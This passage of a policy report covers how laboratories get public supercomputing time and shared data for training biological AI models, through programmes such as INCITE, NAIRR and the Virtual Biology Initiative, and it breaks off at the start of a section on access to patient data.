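Laboratories that can't afford to buy a large cluster, or to rent one for months, often apply for time on a public machine. Getting it can take most of a year, and groups that get time still have to queue for each job. Newer schemes grant smaller amounts of time within weeks, or let researchers use a model that is already running.

### Applying for time on a national machine

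The US Department of Energy allocates most of Frontier's computing time through a programme called INCITE. Researchers from any country can apply, including those at companies. For 2026, INCITE chose 75 projects to share 60% of the available time on Frontier and on two machines at Argonne National Laboratory, Aurora and Polaris (INCITE, 2025).

INCITE invited proposals in April 2025. Over four months, panels of scientists judged the research in their own disciplines, and staff at the computing centres judged whether each team's software was ready for the machine. A committee then chose the projects, which INCITE announced on 17 November, to start in 2026. A team that had its idea when the call opened therefore waited at least eight months to run its first job.

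Just over half of the 143 proposals succeeded. The applicants asked for 141 million node-hours in total (a node-hour is one node used for one hour). For comparison, Frontier's 9,400 nodes would provide about 82 million a year if they ran nonstop.

The awards are big enough for the largest biological models. ExecutiveGov (2025), a news site about US government contracting, gives the usual size as 500,000 to 1 million node-hours on Frontier or Aurora. At full speed, a Frontier node can do about 1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> low-precision operations a second. At 40% utilisation, training the largest Evo 2 would take:

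2.25 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 1.04 million node-hours

Arc trained Evo 2 on NVIDIA's chips and Frontier uses AMD's, so the real figure would probably be higher. Still, a team with an award at the top of the usual range could train a model close to Evo 2 without paying for the machine.

Many of the biology projects in the INCITE (2026) award list simulate how molecules move. One team has 1.2 million node-hours on Frontier to study how drugs affect a protein that carries citrate into cells. Another has 600,000 to find out why drugs that bind to the same target can have different effects. Some projects train AI models. Silvia Crivelli's team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory used an earlier award to train two language models on the health records of US veterans. Those models can read only 4,096 tokens at a time, but a patient's history often exceeds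 126,000. The team therefore now has 700,000 node-hours on Frontier and 100,000 on Aurora to build a larger model.

The check on software favours groups that have already used a big computer. INCITE sets aside 10% of its time for researchers within ten years of their doctorate, and 14 of them got awards for 2026. A laboratory that wants a few thousand node-hours next month has to get them from another source. The department's second programme, ALCC, is also an annual competition and allocates 10% to 30% of the time on each of four machines, according to insideHPC's *ASCR Leadership Computing Challenge Issues 2026 Call for Proposals* (2025).

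Perlmutter, one of the four, is at the department's NERSC computing centre in California. The department's Joint Genome Institute used NERSC allocations to train GenomeOcean, a genome model with 4 billion parameters. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the training data came from 220 terabytes of metagenomic sequences. The institute built its own model because existing ones did poorly on its everyday work.

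Zhong Wang, a computational biologist at the institute, estimates that training a model of this size could take 50,000 GPU node-hours, or 200,000 GPU-hours on Perlmutter, where each GPU node has four A100s. But when NERSC invited AI projects in 2026, it offered each one at most 10,000 node-hours (Griffin, 2026, *NERSC Opens Perlmutter Supercomputer for AI-for-Science Proposals*). GenomeOcean would need five awards of that size. The largest Evo 2 would need nearly 120, if one H100 is as fast as three A100s.

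Wang's team designed GenomeOcean to run efficiently because GPUs are scarce, and Wang says it is 50 to 100 times faster than other models on some tasks. Even with its allocation of computing time, the team struggled at first with fast-changing AI software and learned to use it from university partners and at workshops. Wang expects training to be 30 to 50 times faster on NERSC's next machine, Doudna, which is due in the first half of 2027. That figure is a rough guess from an article promoting Dell, which is building Doudna. The department promises only that Doudna will have more than ten times Perlmutter's performance.

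Demand for computing time also exceeds supply in other countries. Australia's national scheme received 245 applications for 2.2 billion hours, nearly three times the amount available, according to Pawsey's *Record Demand Highlights Australia's Growing Need for Supercomputing Power*. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025) received 702 applications, 32 more than the year before. These figures are imperfect measures of need because applicants who expect a cut may ask for too much, and the figures leave out researchers who don't apply because they expect to be rejected or don't know how.

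### Queues, prices and time limits

A team that wins an allocation shares the machine with other teams. Researchers submit jobs, specifying how many nodes each one needs and for how long. Software called a scheduler ranks the waiting jobs and starts the highest-ranked one that fits.

Running jobs strictly in order would waste a lot of computing time. If the next job needs 1,000 nodes and only 600 are free, those 600 would sit idle until another 400 became available. NCCS's *Scheduling Policy*, an old set of rules from Oak Ridge's computing centre, describes the usual remedy, backfilling. The scheduler runs small, short jobs on the idle nodes, as long as they will finish before the large job can start. Researchers who ask for less time therefore tend to start sooner. Some centres, including the University of Pittsburgh's, also give short jobs higher priority, as Pitt CRC's *Job Limits & QoS*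 explains.

Many centres also set different rates for different ranks and deduct the node-hours from a team's allocation. NERSC's *QOSes and Charges* lists the rate for priority on Perlmutter as at least double the normal rate. For jobs that NERSC may interrupt, it charges the normal rate for two hours, then a half or a quarter of it. A 24-hour job on one node would use 24 node-hours at the normal rate, at least 48 with priority, and 13 or 7.5 if the researcher accepts interruptions. Teams that accept interruptions can therefore make an allocation last up to three times as long. NERSC keeps CPU and GPU budgets separate, so a team can't spend CPU time on GPUs.

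NERSC lets teams that have used up their allocation run jobs free of charge, and Oak Ridge lets them continue at lower priority, according to OLCF's *Best Practices 2025* (2025). Both policies make use of nodes that might otherwise be idle.

At some universities, groups can also get longer run times by buying hardware. Purdue RCAC's *Job Submission Matrix* lists a limit of two weeks for jobs on processor cores that a group has bought, and 24 hours for jobs on the shared GPUs. NCAR's *Job-submission queues and charges* gives a 12-hour limit for ordinary jobs on Derecho, a US national machine used mainly for weather and climate research.

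Short time limits stop one user from holding the machine for weeks, and they suit laboratories that need many repeats of a modest simulation. They are inconvenient for training a model because each step depends on the one before. The team has to save the model's parameters before the time runs out, submit another job and continue from the saved copy. With a 12-hour limit, training Evo 2 for 32 days would take 64 jobs in a row. If every job after the first waited six hours in the queue, the run would take nearly 48 days. A centre can avoid this by reserving nodes for the team, but then everyone else waits longer.

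The annual calendar also causes problems for AI developers, because somebody else may release a better base model between their application and the start of their work. A team that applied to INCITE in April 2025, just after Evo 2 came out, would have started work around the time Basecamp Research announced a newer model, EDEN. A team that simulates a protein can usually work out a year ahead how much computing it will need, because the protein and the equations stay the same.

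Conciatore and colleagues at the Swiss national centre consider supercomputers well suited to the initial, large-scale training of a model, because it keeps many connected processors busy at once. They think supercomputers fit less well with fine-tuning, where users want to try things quickly, and inference, where a model has to be available all the time.

### The National AI Research Resource

The US NSF, the National Science Foundation, started a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024 to offer a quicker route. The NAIRR combines time on existing public machines with donations from companies. Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe how to get some of it:

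1. The researcher sends in a proposal of up to three pages, at any time of year. It has to include a calculation of how much computing the project needs.
2. At least two reviewers read it in a round that takes place about once a month. They look at the method, the team's experience and whether the project can start straight away.
3. A committee with a member from every provider matches the successful projects to machines, and may change the amount or the machine.
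4. The researcher gets an answer within three months of applying, and an account one to three weeks later.

People without test results to put in a proposal can ask for a start-up project, which lasts up to three months on one machine. They fill in a form and get an answer within two weeks. This helps small laboratories, because one common reason for rejection is failing to show that the method will work at the proposed scale.

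Applicants must work at an organisation in the United States and publish their results openly, and only some companies are eligible. They must also use their computing time within 12 months, so a laboratory can't reserve GPUs for measurements that will take two years to collect.

The NAIRR has enough capacity for many small projects but not for several large ones. In 2024, *The NAIRR Pilot*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, estimated that the NAIRR's public machines were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. But 87.5% of that capacity came from one old supercomputer, Summit, which was due to close that October. The public machines that Dahan and colleagues listed in January 2026 have 1,360 GPUs of the H100 generation and about 900 A100s. Counting three A100s as one H100, these GPUs provide a third of the capacity estimated in 2024, excluding older chips and company donations.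 Other researchers use these machines too.

Of the machines with H100-class chips, Vista in Texas has the most, with 608. It would need about 107 days to train the largest Evo 2 at 40% utilisation, if nobody else used it. By comparison, Isambard-AI in Bristol, the largest machine in the UK's AI Research Resource, opened in 2025 with 5,448 NVIDIA chips of the same generation and could do the same work in about 12 days.

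Donations add to the NAIRR's capacity but are less dependable. The cloud company Voltage Park promised a million H100-hours, according to NSF. That would have cost $2.7 million at the October price, but it covers less than two-thirds of one Evo 2 run. NVIDIA, Amazon and Google, three of the six cloud providers on the NAIRR's list, had paused their offers by January 2026. A team that has adapted its software to one company's cloud may have to redo the work if the offer ends. Donors also see the proposals, although applicants who want only public machines can ask that companies not see theirs.

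In September 2026, NSF gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre for the NAIRR, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as its partner. The operations centre's tasks include building a single website for applications, training users and coordinating the providers (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). This could make applying easier and help people use their computing time well, but the money is for organisation and support, so the NAIRR will still need others to supply processors.

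The National AI Research Resource also has no permanent legal basis. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill in 2026 to give it one, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. An earlier government task force recommended a budget of $2.6 billion.

NSF's $100 million programme will support up to ten regional computing hubs, because NSF considers access "highly uneven across the nation". The federal money pays for coordination, staff and training, while states, universities, companies and charities contribute the computers. A state with a rich university and a large technology company will find it much easier to provide computers than a state with neither, so access may remain somewhat uneven.

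### Sharing a model that is already running

Many biologists only want answers from a finished model. An allocation is a clumsy way to get them, since every team has to install the model, load it onto GPUs and leave those GPUs idle between requests. A shared service keeps one copy running at the centre for everyone. Researchers with an account send requests from an ordinary computer and get the results back.

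Argonne launched such a service in 2026. MeriTalk reports that the service offers general language models from Google, Meta and OpenAI, Argonne's own AuroraGPT, and some models for science and for analysing images. Argonne also controls when a model changes, whereas companies sometimes update the models on their own services without notice, which can make it impossible to repeat an analysis. The users that Argonne named all work at Department of Energy laboratories. A university biologist with an unusual protein model would gain little from the service unless Argonne agreed to add that model.

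The Swiss centre is building something similar and has set aside about a dozen of its more than 2,500 nodes for such services. Conciatore and colleagues point out that these expensive nodes may stand idle when few people are asking questions, while a batch queue nearly always has another job to run. They also want the centre to be ready for the European Union's AI Factories, which aim to open supercomputers to start-ups and small companies and have the life sciences as one of their main fields. Many of these firms have never used a supercomputer, so giving them an allocation of time and access to a batch queue would not help much.

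### One large run or hundreds of small ones

Suppose a public agency has 1.56 million H100-hours (about $4.3 million) to give out, enough to train the largest Evo 2 model once at 40% utilisation. The agency could allocate all of them to training one base model or divide them among teams that fine-tune existing models.

The table uses 6ND for all the projects. It assumes that each fine-tuning team makes 20 attempts, since the first settings rarely work best.

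| Project | GPU-hours per attempt | GPU-hours per project | Projects in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the largest Evo 2 | 1.56 million | 1.56 million | 1 |
| Fine-tune the largest Evo 2 on a billion letters of DNA | 168 | 3,360 | About 460 |
| Fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 on the same data | 29 | 580 | About 2,700 |
| Fine-tune the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 on 100 million amino acids | 0.27 | 5.4 | About 290,000 |

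Small teams often use their GPUs less efficiently. At 10% utilisation, the budget would cover a quarter as many fine-tuning projects, or about 115 in the second row.

The last row is unrealistic, because there aren't 290,000 groups with a suitable dataset. Epoch AI found only 253 fine-tuned models in its 2026 database. Even if each had used as much GPU time as a project in the second row, the total would be about 850,000 GPU-hours, or 55% of the budget. An agency that offered GPU time only for fine-tuning would probably run out of good proposals before it used up the time. It might do better to spend some of the money on labelled data or engineers.

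But fine-tuning requires an existing base model. A base model can be worth hundreds of small projects if many people use it, as happened with ESM-2, but most get little reuse. Another general genome model would have to compete with Evo 2, which is already free to download. A large training run is much easier to justify when no open model covers the data researchers need, which was the Joint Genome Institute's reason for building GenomeOcean. Starting with a small version is also safer, since a failed large run would use up everyone's computing time.

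### Whether biology should have its own share

Some computing capacity already goes to biology by agreement rather than by competition. ExecutiveGov reports that the Department of Energy will use its supercomputers, laboratories and imaging equipment to model cells under a programme that Biohub and the US government announced in October 2026. The National Academies had recommended that federal agencies pay for AI hardware so that researchers could train models specifically on biological data.

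The best argument for this is that a project that spends three years measuring cells needs processors when the data are ready, and it can't count on getting them then through an annual competition. Biologists may also lose out in an open pool if reviewers prefer teams with a long record on supercomputers. And they compete with projects that can use almost any amount of computing time. AuroraGPT, a general language model for science, has 3 million node-hours on Aurora for 2026, while the largest Frontier award to any of the biology projects described above is 1.2 million.

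A fixed share has drawbacks, though. If Australia had reserved a tenth of its computing time for biology, applicants in other fields would have competed for less time when the supply was already nearly three times oversubscribed. Some of the reserved time might go to biology projects weaker than those displaced in other fields. Reserved time might also go unused when data arrive late, unless the centre runs other users' interruptible jobs in the meantime.

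It's also hard to say what counts as biology. INCITE's chemistry category includes a project to train an AI model for designing drugs that act on RNA, with 1.3 million node-hours on Aurora, and a project on the proteins that plants use to split water. Any published figure for biology's share would depend on how the agency classified projects like these, and a quota would give applicants a reason to relabel their work.

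Reserving time for a particular project, with an expiry date, avoids most of these difficulties. The agency can compare the project with others before committing, and can require that the data be nearly ready. A permanent quota makes less sense in a field where many models are short of data.

### Whether public computing time changes the research

GenomeOcean and the two models of veterans' health records were built with public allocations of computing time, so these schemes can produce working models. It is less clear that the schemes were needed, since the same teams might otherwise have rented GPUs, found a partner with a cluster or trained smaller models that worked nearly as well.

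Officials have mostly measured how many people the NAIRR reaches. When a member of Congress asked how to judge the pilot, one official named the number of underserved researchers and the variety of their projects, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). By this standard the pilot has done fairly well. Bruch reports that it connected about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states, with AI resources in its first two and a half years. These figures don't show whether a team's allocation led to a useful model, or how the pilot has affected the gap between rich companies and everyone else, which CSET called an open question in 2024.

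A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly won computing time with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should be mostly similar otherwise, so any later difference in the models they released, or in how often other people used those models, would probably be due to the computing time. INCITE has too few biology proposals for this. The NAIRR has many more, and reviewers have already assessed each one, so NSF could follow up both groups fairly cheaply. It would also need to ask the unsuccessful applicants whether they found GPUs elsewhere. If most of them did, the allocations may be saving laboratories money without changing much of the science.

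## Programmes that pool data, computing power and laboratories

Computing time is of little use to a team without training data. No single laboratory can treat and sequence enough cells to train cell models, so governments, charities and companies have started joint programmes that pay for measurements, computers and data storage together. The largest, the Virtual Biology Initiative, had commitments of $1.8 billion by October 2026, though more than a quarter of that is money the US government spent years ago.

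### What the partners have to settle

The partners have to choose which data to produce, because they can't measure everything. Testing how 400 types of human cell respond to 1,000 drugs, at three doses and three points in time, would involve 3.6 million combinations. Measuring 200 cells for each would take 720 million cells, and testing the drugs in pairs would take about 500 times as many cells. Any programme therefore leaves out most of the possible experiments, and its models will be weakest where nobody took measurements.

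A proposal in *Emerging Technology*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group, would have scientists from several fields choose the target datasets and assess how much data each needs. Nonprofit organisations would then coordinate the laboratories. Nonprofits may find this easier than university groups, since academics build careers on discoveries rather than on datasets for other people.

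Data from different laboratories also have to be compatible. In April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which the US Congress set up to advise it, proposed a definition of AI-ready data in *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*. Each dataset would include the raw measurements, all the controls and a machine-readable description, and other people's software could retrieve it within a year of collection. Developers of cell models need the controls to rule out batch effects. The commission wants NIST, the US standards agency, to test the definition for two years before federal funders require it, in case it burdens laboratories too much.

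Access is harder to agree on because the partners' interests conflict. Companies that help pay may want a head start on their rivals, and governments may want to keep some foreign users out.

Someone also has to keep the data after the first grant ends. If each cell produces about a megabyte of raw sequence data, a trillion cells would fill 1,000 petabytes, 20 times the size of the Sequence Read Archive. A five-year programme can pay to produce such a collection without making anyone responsible for it after its funding ends.

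### Three designs

A programme can copy data into one central store, link existing stores so that researchers can search them from one place, or organise a consortium of laboratories to produce new data.

| Design | Advantage | Drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central store | A single team can enforce one format and check every entry | Copying is expensive, and one break-in or budget cut affects the whole collection | China National GeneBank DataBase |
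| Linked stores with a single entry point | The data stay with the people who understand them | Every store has to describe its data in a compatible way and keep doing so | BRIDGE |
| Consortium that produces new data | Laboratories can plan the measurements around what a model needs | It costs far more, and the funders influence what gets measured | Virtual Biology Initiative |

Linking data stores is probably the best value where measurements exist but are hard to find, as with much microbial data. It would do little for models that predict the effects of drugs, because most of the measurements of treated cells they need aren't in any store.

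Thousands of laboratories built up the Protein Data Bank without a consortium. Each measured the proteins it cared about and submitted the results to one archive, which required a common format. This worked because a single protein structure is useful by itself. A measurement of one drug's effect on one type of cell is much less useful until it can be compared with measurements of other drugs and cells made in the same way, so a cell programme needs more planning from the start.

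### The Virtual Biology Initiative

Biohub, the nonprofit founded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, launched an initiative in April 2026 to collect enough data within five years to build a "virtual cell", a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a drug or some other change. Two US government agencies and three companies joined on 7 October. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) puts the total commitment at $1.8 billion.

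| Contributor | Amount | What it covers | New in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for measuring technology and $100 million for research outside Biohub | No, Biohub pledged it in April |
| US Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computation | Newly announced, but perhaps partly from existing budgets |
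| Google DeepMind, Isomorphic Labs and Meta | $300 million together | New technology and datasets | Yes |
| US National Institutes of Health (NIH) | More than $500 million | Datasets and repositories that earlier federal grants paid for | No, the government has already spent it |

Only about $800 million of the total was therefore new that day, and future spending comes to about $1.3 billion. *Zuckerberg atrai Google e governo dos EUA para megaprojeto de IA* (2026), in the Brazilian magazine Exame, also describes the total as a mixture of new commitments, earlier investments, data and infrastructure.

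Even the Department of Energy's share may not all be extra money for biology. The department will draw on supercomputers, X-ray sources and microscopes, many of which it already runs. According to *Biological and Environmental Research (BER)* (Koch, 2026), the budget of the department's main biology and environment programme fell from $900 million in 2024 to $854 million in 2026. A contribution of $100 million a year would be about 12% of the 2026 budget, and if it comes out of that budget, other projects will have to shrink.

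For its part, the NIH has promised to coordinate existing data, which Biohub will help standardise for training. NIH (2026) calls the result "SI-ready", which means AI-ready. On 29 September President Trump ordered US agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order gives the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI (MeriTalk, *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*). Standardising existing data is useful, but it can't supply results from experiments that nobody has done.

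Alex Rives, Biohub's head of science, told Reuters that current datasets contain hundreds of millions of cells and that an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. If the partners spent the entire $1.3 billion on measuring cells, they would have $1.30 per cell for a billion cells and about an eighth of a cent per cell for a trillion. This helps explain why Biohub is putting so much into better instruments, including microscopes that can image up to billions of cells in living tissue. Biohub (2026) said in April that the $400 million would also pay for producing data at scale, so it isn't clear how much will go to instruments.

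The target of trillions of cells is a forecast, and their variety may matter more than their number. Fourteen years of new protein sequences improved one family of protein models surprisingly little, perhaps because so many of the sequences were similar. A dataset of a trillion cells could have the same problem if most came from a few easily grown cell lines.

Rives expects a first dataset in about a year and accurate models within five, according to CNA's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*. Outside researchers will wait longer for some of the data because companies that fund the work get exclusive access for a year, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*. If companies pay for part of the first dataset and it is ready in October 2027, that part would become public in October 2028. Rives said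 the government-funded work would have no such restriction. It is less clear what will happen to a dataset jointly funded by a company and the government.

### The Genesis Mission's laboratories and data stores

The Department of Energy is contributing through the Genesis Mission, a national programme to use AI in science that Trump launched in November 2025. It began with $320 million to prepare the national laboratories' data, train models and build computing infrastructure, according to FedScoop's *Energy official emphasizes tempo, accountability in reaching key Genesis Mission goals*. By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined, and the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) announced that 278 projects across all the sciences had been selected.

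Three of its projects deal with biological data or laboratories. OPAL links automated laboratories at the Berkeley, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Pacific Northwest national laboratories. Robots run experiments and store the results in a standard form. Developers train models on these results, and AI agents will eventually use the models to manage further experiments. Berkeley Lab's part, according to its *Foundational AI Models to Accelerate Biological Discovery*, is to build models that link microbes' genes to their functions. The uses include making fuels and recovering minerals, which drug companies have little reason to fund.

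BRIDGE links data stores that the department already pays for but that are hard to use together, because each was organised for different work. A developer who wants everything known about one soil bacterium has to search four stores in four different ways, then work out which records belong together. The Joint Genome Institute files data under the scientist and the research proposal, and the National Microbiome Data Collaborative organises its records around physical samples. A third store focuses on instruments and a fourth on projects.

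The project's website, *BRIDGE*, sets out the planned remedy:

1. Each partner keeps its data in its own "lakehouse", a system that stores raw files and searchable tables together.
2. Data stewards from the partner organisations write formal descriptions of what the records contain, building on formats already in use.
3. Each lakehouse publishes a directory of its holdings.
4. A central registry indexes the directories, so that a scientist can find out what exists and where it is.

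The system is still in development. LAMBDA will apply the same approach to structural biology and imaging. BerkeleyBOP's *LAMBDA* lists a common data model as the project's first goal, along with tools for importing data from several of the department's facilities. Neither project can recover descriptions that scientists never wrote down.

OPAL needs good record-keeping because robots without shared formats and quality checks will produce inconsistent data faster, as Holko, Wilbanks and Howell (2026) warn in *AI-Ready Biodata Is America’s Next Strategic Infrastructure*. However, robots can automatically record the temperature, batch and time of every step, which a busy student may not do.

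The NIH's branch of the programme, the Bio Genesis Mission, began in July 2026 with the goal of doubling the pace of biomedical innovation within five to ten years (NIH, *Bio Genesis Mission*). There is no agreed measure of that pace, so it will be hard to tell whether the NIH succeeds. The mission's six subjects range from predicting living systems to childhood cancer. NIH's *Statement on the Launch of the Bio Genesis Mission* (2026) mentions more than $1.2 billion "aligned to" them, a total that combines money committed in 2026 with money planned for 2027. Much of it may go to research that the NIH would have funded anyway.

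### American plans that still need a decision

The NSCEB wants a national Web of Biological Data, which would go further than BRIDGE. Researchers would use a single entry point to find data from federally funded work, and eventually from other sources. A Department of Energy laboratory would manage the Web, which would mostly link existing stores but could also host new data and provide tools for analysing them. Security rules would vary with the data, since a plant genome needs less protection than a patient's records.

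The commission argues that the NIH's collections are among the best in the world, but that answering one question can take months because the data are spread over separate databases that nobody designed to be used together. Chris Kinsinger, who works on data resources at the NIH, made a similar argument in September 2026. According to MeriTalk, he thinks joining separate data stores will affect the speed of biomedical research more than AI alone will.

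Congress has not created the Web. Senator Todd Young, who chairs the commission, and three colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create it on 11 June 2026. U.S. Congress' *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Senate's energy committee, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists a matching House bill in the science committee. In August, AIP's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026) listed no action on the Senate bill since its introduction. If Congress does not pass the legislation before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

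Other proposals from the commission are in a similar position. A member of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026) in March. NSCEB's *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* describes another bill, which would fund the sequencing of plants, animals and microbes on public land. In September two House committee leaders asked the Department of Energy, the NIH and the National Science Foundation whether they had followed the commission's advice, according to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026). The agencies can follow some of that advice without a new law. Koch's slides include a planned Department of Energy data facility that would do part of what the Web is meant to do.

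The National Academies also advise federal agencies to treat biological databases as strategic assets, which means recording provenance and paying for continuous maintenance. They think a partnership with companies is a reasonable way to run a pilot, but that a lasting national resource needs a dedicated organisation. This is also good advice for the Virtual Biology Initiative, because a useful dataset could last for fifty years and the initiative's partners have committed money for five.

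A separate National Academies committee proposed a defence research network called BioCATALYST in its *Strategic Report on Research and Development in Biotechnology for Defense Innovation* (2025). The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies would lead the network, which would connect hubs for AI, data and automated experiments. Universities and companies would share data and tools in an unclassified part, while people with security clearance would work in a classified part. The committee expects the first databases within three years and a mature network in eight to ten. It gives no total cost because that depends on how much the network can draw on existing programmes.

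BioCATALYST would add another set of databases to a system that already has too many separate ones. The committee wants NIST to set standards that connect the hubs, which would help if they match those used by the NIH and the Department of Energy. Results from the classified part might never reach other biologists.

### Europe and China

Europe relies more on linking data stores and paying for their upkeep. More than 20 countries plan to let researchers use at least a million human genomes across borders, under an agreement called 1+ Million Genomes. The genomes stay in each country because health data are subject to national as well as European law. The European Commission's €57 million for UniProt and two other resources is far less than $1.8 billion, but it pays for routine maintenance, which big announcements tend to leave out. Europe also has projects that produce data, such as LIGAND-AI,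 which is collecting measurements of how small molecules bind to proteins.

China has gone further towards a central store. The China National GeneBank DataBase, in Shenzhen, lets users archive, share and analyse many kinds of biological data in one place. Holko and colleagues think this reduces the work of building models from data, and that China's main advantage is coordination rather than size. They also list weaknesses: data have grown faster than the capacity to check them, hospitals and laboratories follow different standards, and strict reviews slow the transfer of human genetic data abroad.

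Holko and colleagues offer thin evidence for a Chinese lead. They point to a market for prenatal genetic tests worth about $608 million in 2023, which shows that Chinese companies sequence a lot of DNA but not that anyone has trained better models on it. The best-known very large Chinese protein model, xTrimo, learned mainly from public international databases. Holko and colleagues also call biological data the "binding constraint" on AI in biotechnology. That claim is too broad, because developers of DNA models are likely to run short of computing power first.

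The NSCEB complains that China uses other countries' public data while closing off its own. This is partly true, especially of human genetic data. But China also runs one of the centres that process new structures for the Protein Data Bank, and anyone can download those structures for free.

### What earlier joint projects suggest

Supporters of these programmes often compare them to the Human Genome Project, which sequenced most of the human genome between 1990 and 2003 for about $3 billion. That project had an unusually clear goal, a single reference sequence of about 3 billion letters, so it was easy to measure how much was missing. A virtual cell has no comparable endpoint, because there is always another cell type, drug or dose to test. The Biohub partners would need to choose their own test of success, such as how well a model predicts the way cells from a new laboratory respond to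 drugs that were not in its training data.

The genome project also had a much stricter release rule. At a 1996 meeting in Bermuda, its leaders agreed to publish new stretches of sequence within 24 hours if possible. This gave no funder or laboratory a head start and made it hard to patent the sequence before others could see it.

The company Celera sequenced the human genome at the same time as the public project and restricted commercial use of its data. In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), the economist Heidi Williams measured the effect of these restrictions by comparing genes that Celera had sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. Celera's control of a gene lasted two years at most, until the public project sequenced it too. Even so, the restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

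That result is a reason to worry about a year of exclusive access, but the two cases differ. The public project was going to sequence Celera's genes anyway, so the restrictions mostly delayed work on data that would soon have been free. Without the $300 million from companies, some of the planned cell data might never exist, or might stay inside a drug company permanently. A year's delay is much better than either outcome, but how good the arrangement is depends on whether the companies, one of which Zuckerberg runs, would have paid without exclusive access.

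Biological measurements also stay useful for a long time. Developers still train on protein structures from the 1990s, so a dataset that becomes public in 2028 will still have most of its scientific value. The companies will have used the year to train models, choose drug targets and perhaps file patents. Biohub could limit the harm by publishing a description of each dataset immediately, so that other laboratories don't spend money repeating the experiments.

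The NIH's Protein Structure Initiative, which ran from 2000 to 2015, chose many proteins because they looked unlike anything in the archive. Critics complained that biologists had little use for the resulting structures, and the NIH ended the programme. But unusual examples help a structure predictor learn, and AlphaFold's training data included the initiative's structures. A panel of biologists who chose only the proteins they were already studying would probably have produced a worse training set.

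Programmes to make existing data AI-ready have a more modest record. In 2022 the NIH announced Bridge2AI, with $130 million over four years for new datasets and standards, as AIwire's *NIH Launches Bridge2AI Program to Expand AI Usage* (2022) reports. Four years later NIH officials were still describing scattered data as a central problem. That is not enough to call Bridge2AI a failure, because it received less than a tenth of one per cent of the agency's annual budget, but it is a reason not to expect quick results from the latest round of standardisation.

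### Who benefits, and who decides

The sponsors of the Web of Biological Data describe it as a national database for American researchers and innovators, according to WTRE's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource*. Favouring them is understandable because American taxpayers fund a large share of the world's public biological data, and foreign competitors can download it without giving anything back. There are also good security reasons to protect some records, and in September members of Congress introduced a bill to treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure (National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

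A country that closes its data risks losing access to everyone else's. In 2023 the Protein Data Bank's US centre processed only about two-fifths of the world's new structures, so an archive limited to those would have grown less than half as fast. A country also can't take back data that others have already copied. The United States would probably lose more than it gained by barring foreigners from ordinary data on proteins, microbes and plants.

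Friendly countries could make exceptions for one another, though this takes a lot of negotiation. Japan became the Genesis Mission's first foreign partner in a $1 billion agreement. FedScoop's *US, Japan enter $1B strategic partnership to fuel Genesis Mission efforts* reports that each country's researchers will get the same permissions as domestic researchers in the other, but officials were still discussing how to share important data.

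Funders can also shape a programme by choosing what it measures, even if they don't restrict access. Holko and colleagues argue that companies tend to pay for data that will make money soon, which leaves gaps in long-term studies and in fields such as agriculture. Many existing genetic datasets also come mostly from people of European ancestry. Companies are providing about 23% of the initiative's planned future spending, and Rives intends to approach drug companies next. These companies will prefer to measure cells and diseases that matter to their own projects.

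Some of those preferences would be harmless, since drug companies want accurate measurements too. But a few large contributors could end up setting the plan for a resource that thousands of laboratories depend on. The partners could have independent scientists choose a fixed share of the experiments and publish their reasons, much as public supercomputing centres use outside reviewers to judge applications. The government is contributing more than the companies, so its agencies are well placed to insist on this.

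## Training on data that cannot be freely copied

A joint programme can pay for new measurements, but it can't publish a patient's genome merely because the data are well organised. A genome identifies one person, reveals something about their relatives, and can't be changed after a leak. Removing names offers limited protection. In 2008 the geneticist Nils Homer and colleagues showed that someone who already had a person's DNA profile could often tell from a study's published averages whether that person had taken part. NIH then removed such averages from its public website for several years.

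Consent sets limits too, since a volunteer who agreed to cancer research hasn't agreed to have their data used to train a general-purpose model. Companies withhold data that would help their rivals, governments want to keep citizens' health records away from hostile states, and many countries want a share of what companies earn from the DNA of their wildlife. Some pathogen data are also a biosecurity risk. These reasons call for different controls. A committee can check that a project fits the consent form, but this doesn't help a drug company that doesn't want outsiders to see its results at all.

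### Two ways into American patient data

NIH uses two main systems for data on people's DNA and health. The Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds data from many separate studies and releases copies to approved researchers. The All of Us Research Program is a single study that aims to enrol at least a million Americans, and researchers have to work inside its secure cloud workspace. The table shows how a request moves through each system, based on NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP* and All of Us's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

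| Stage | dbGaP | All of Us |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Permanent senior staff, who can add students and postdocs to their projects | Researchers whose institution has signed an agreement |
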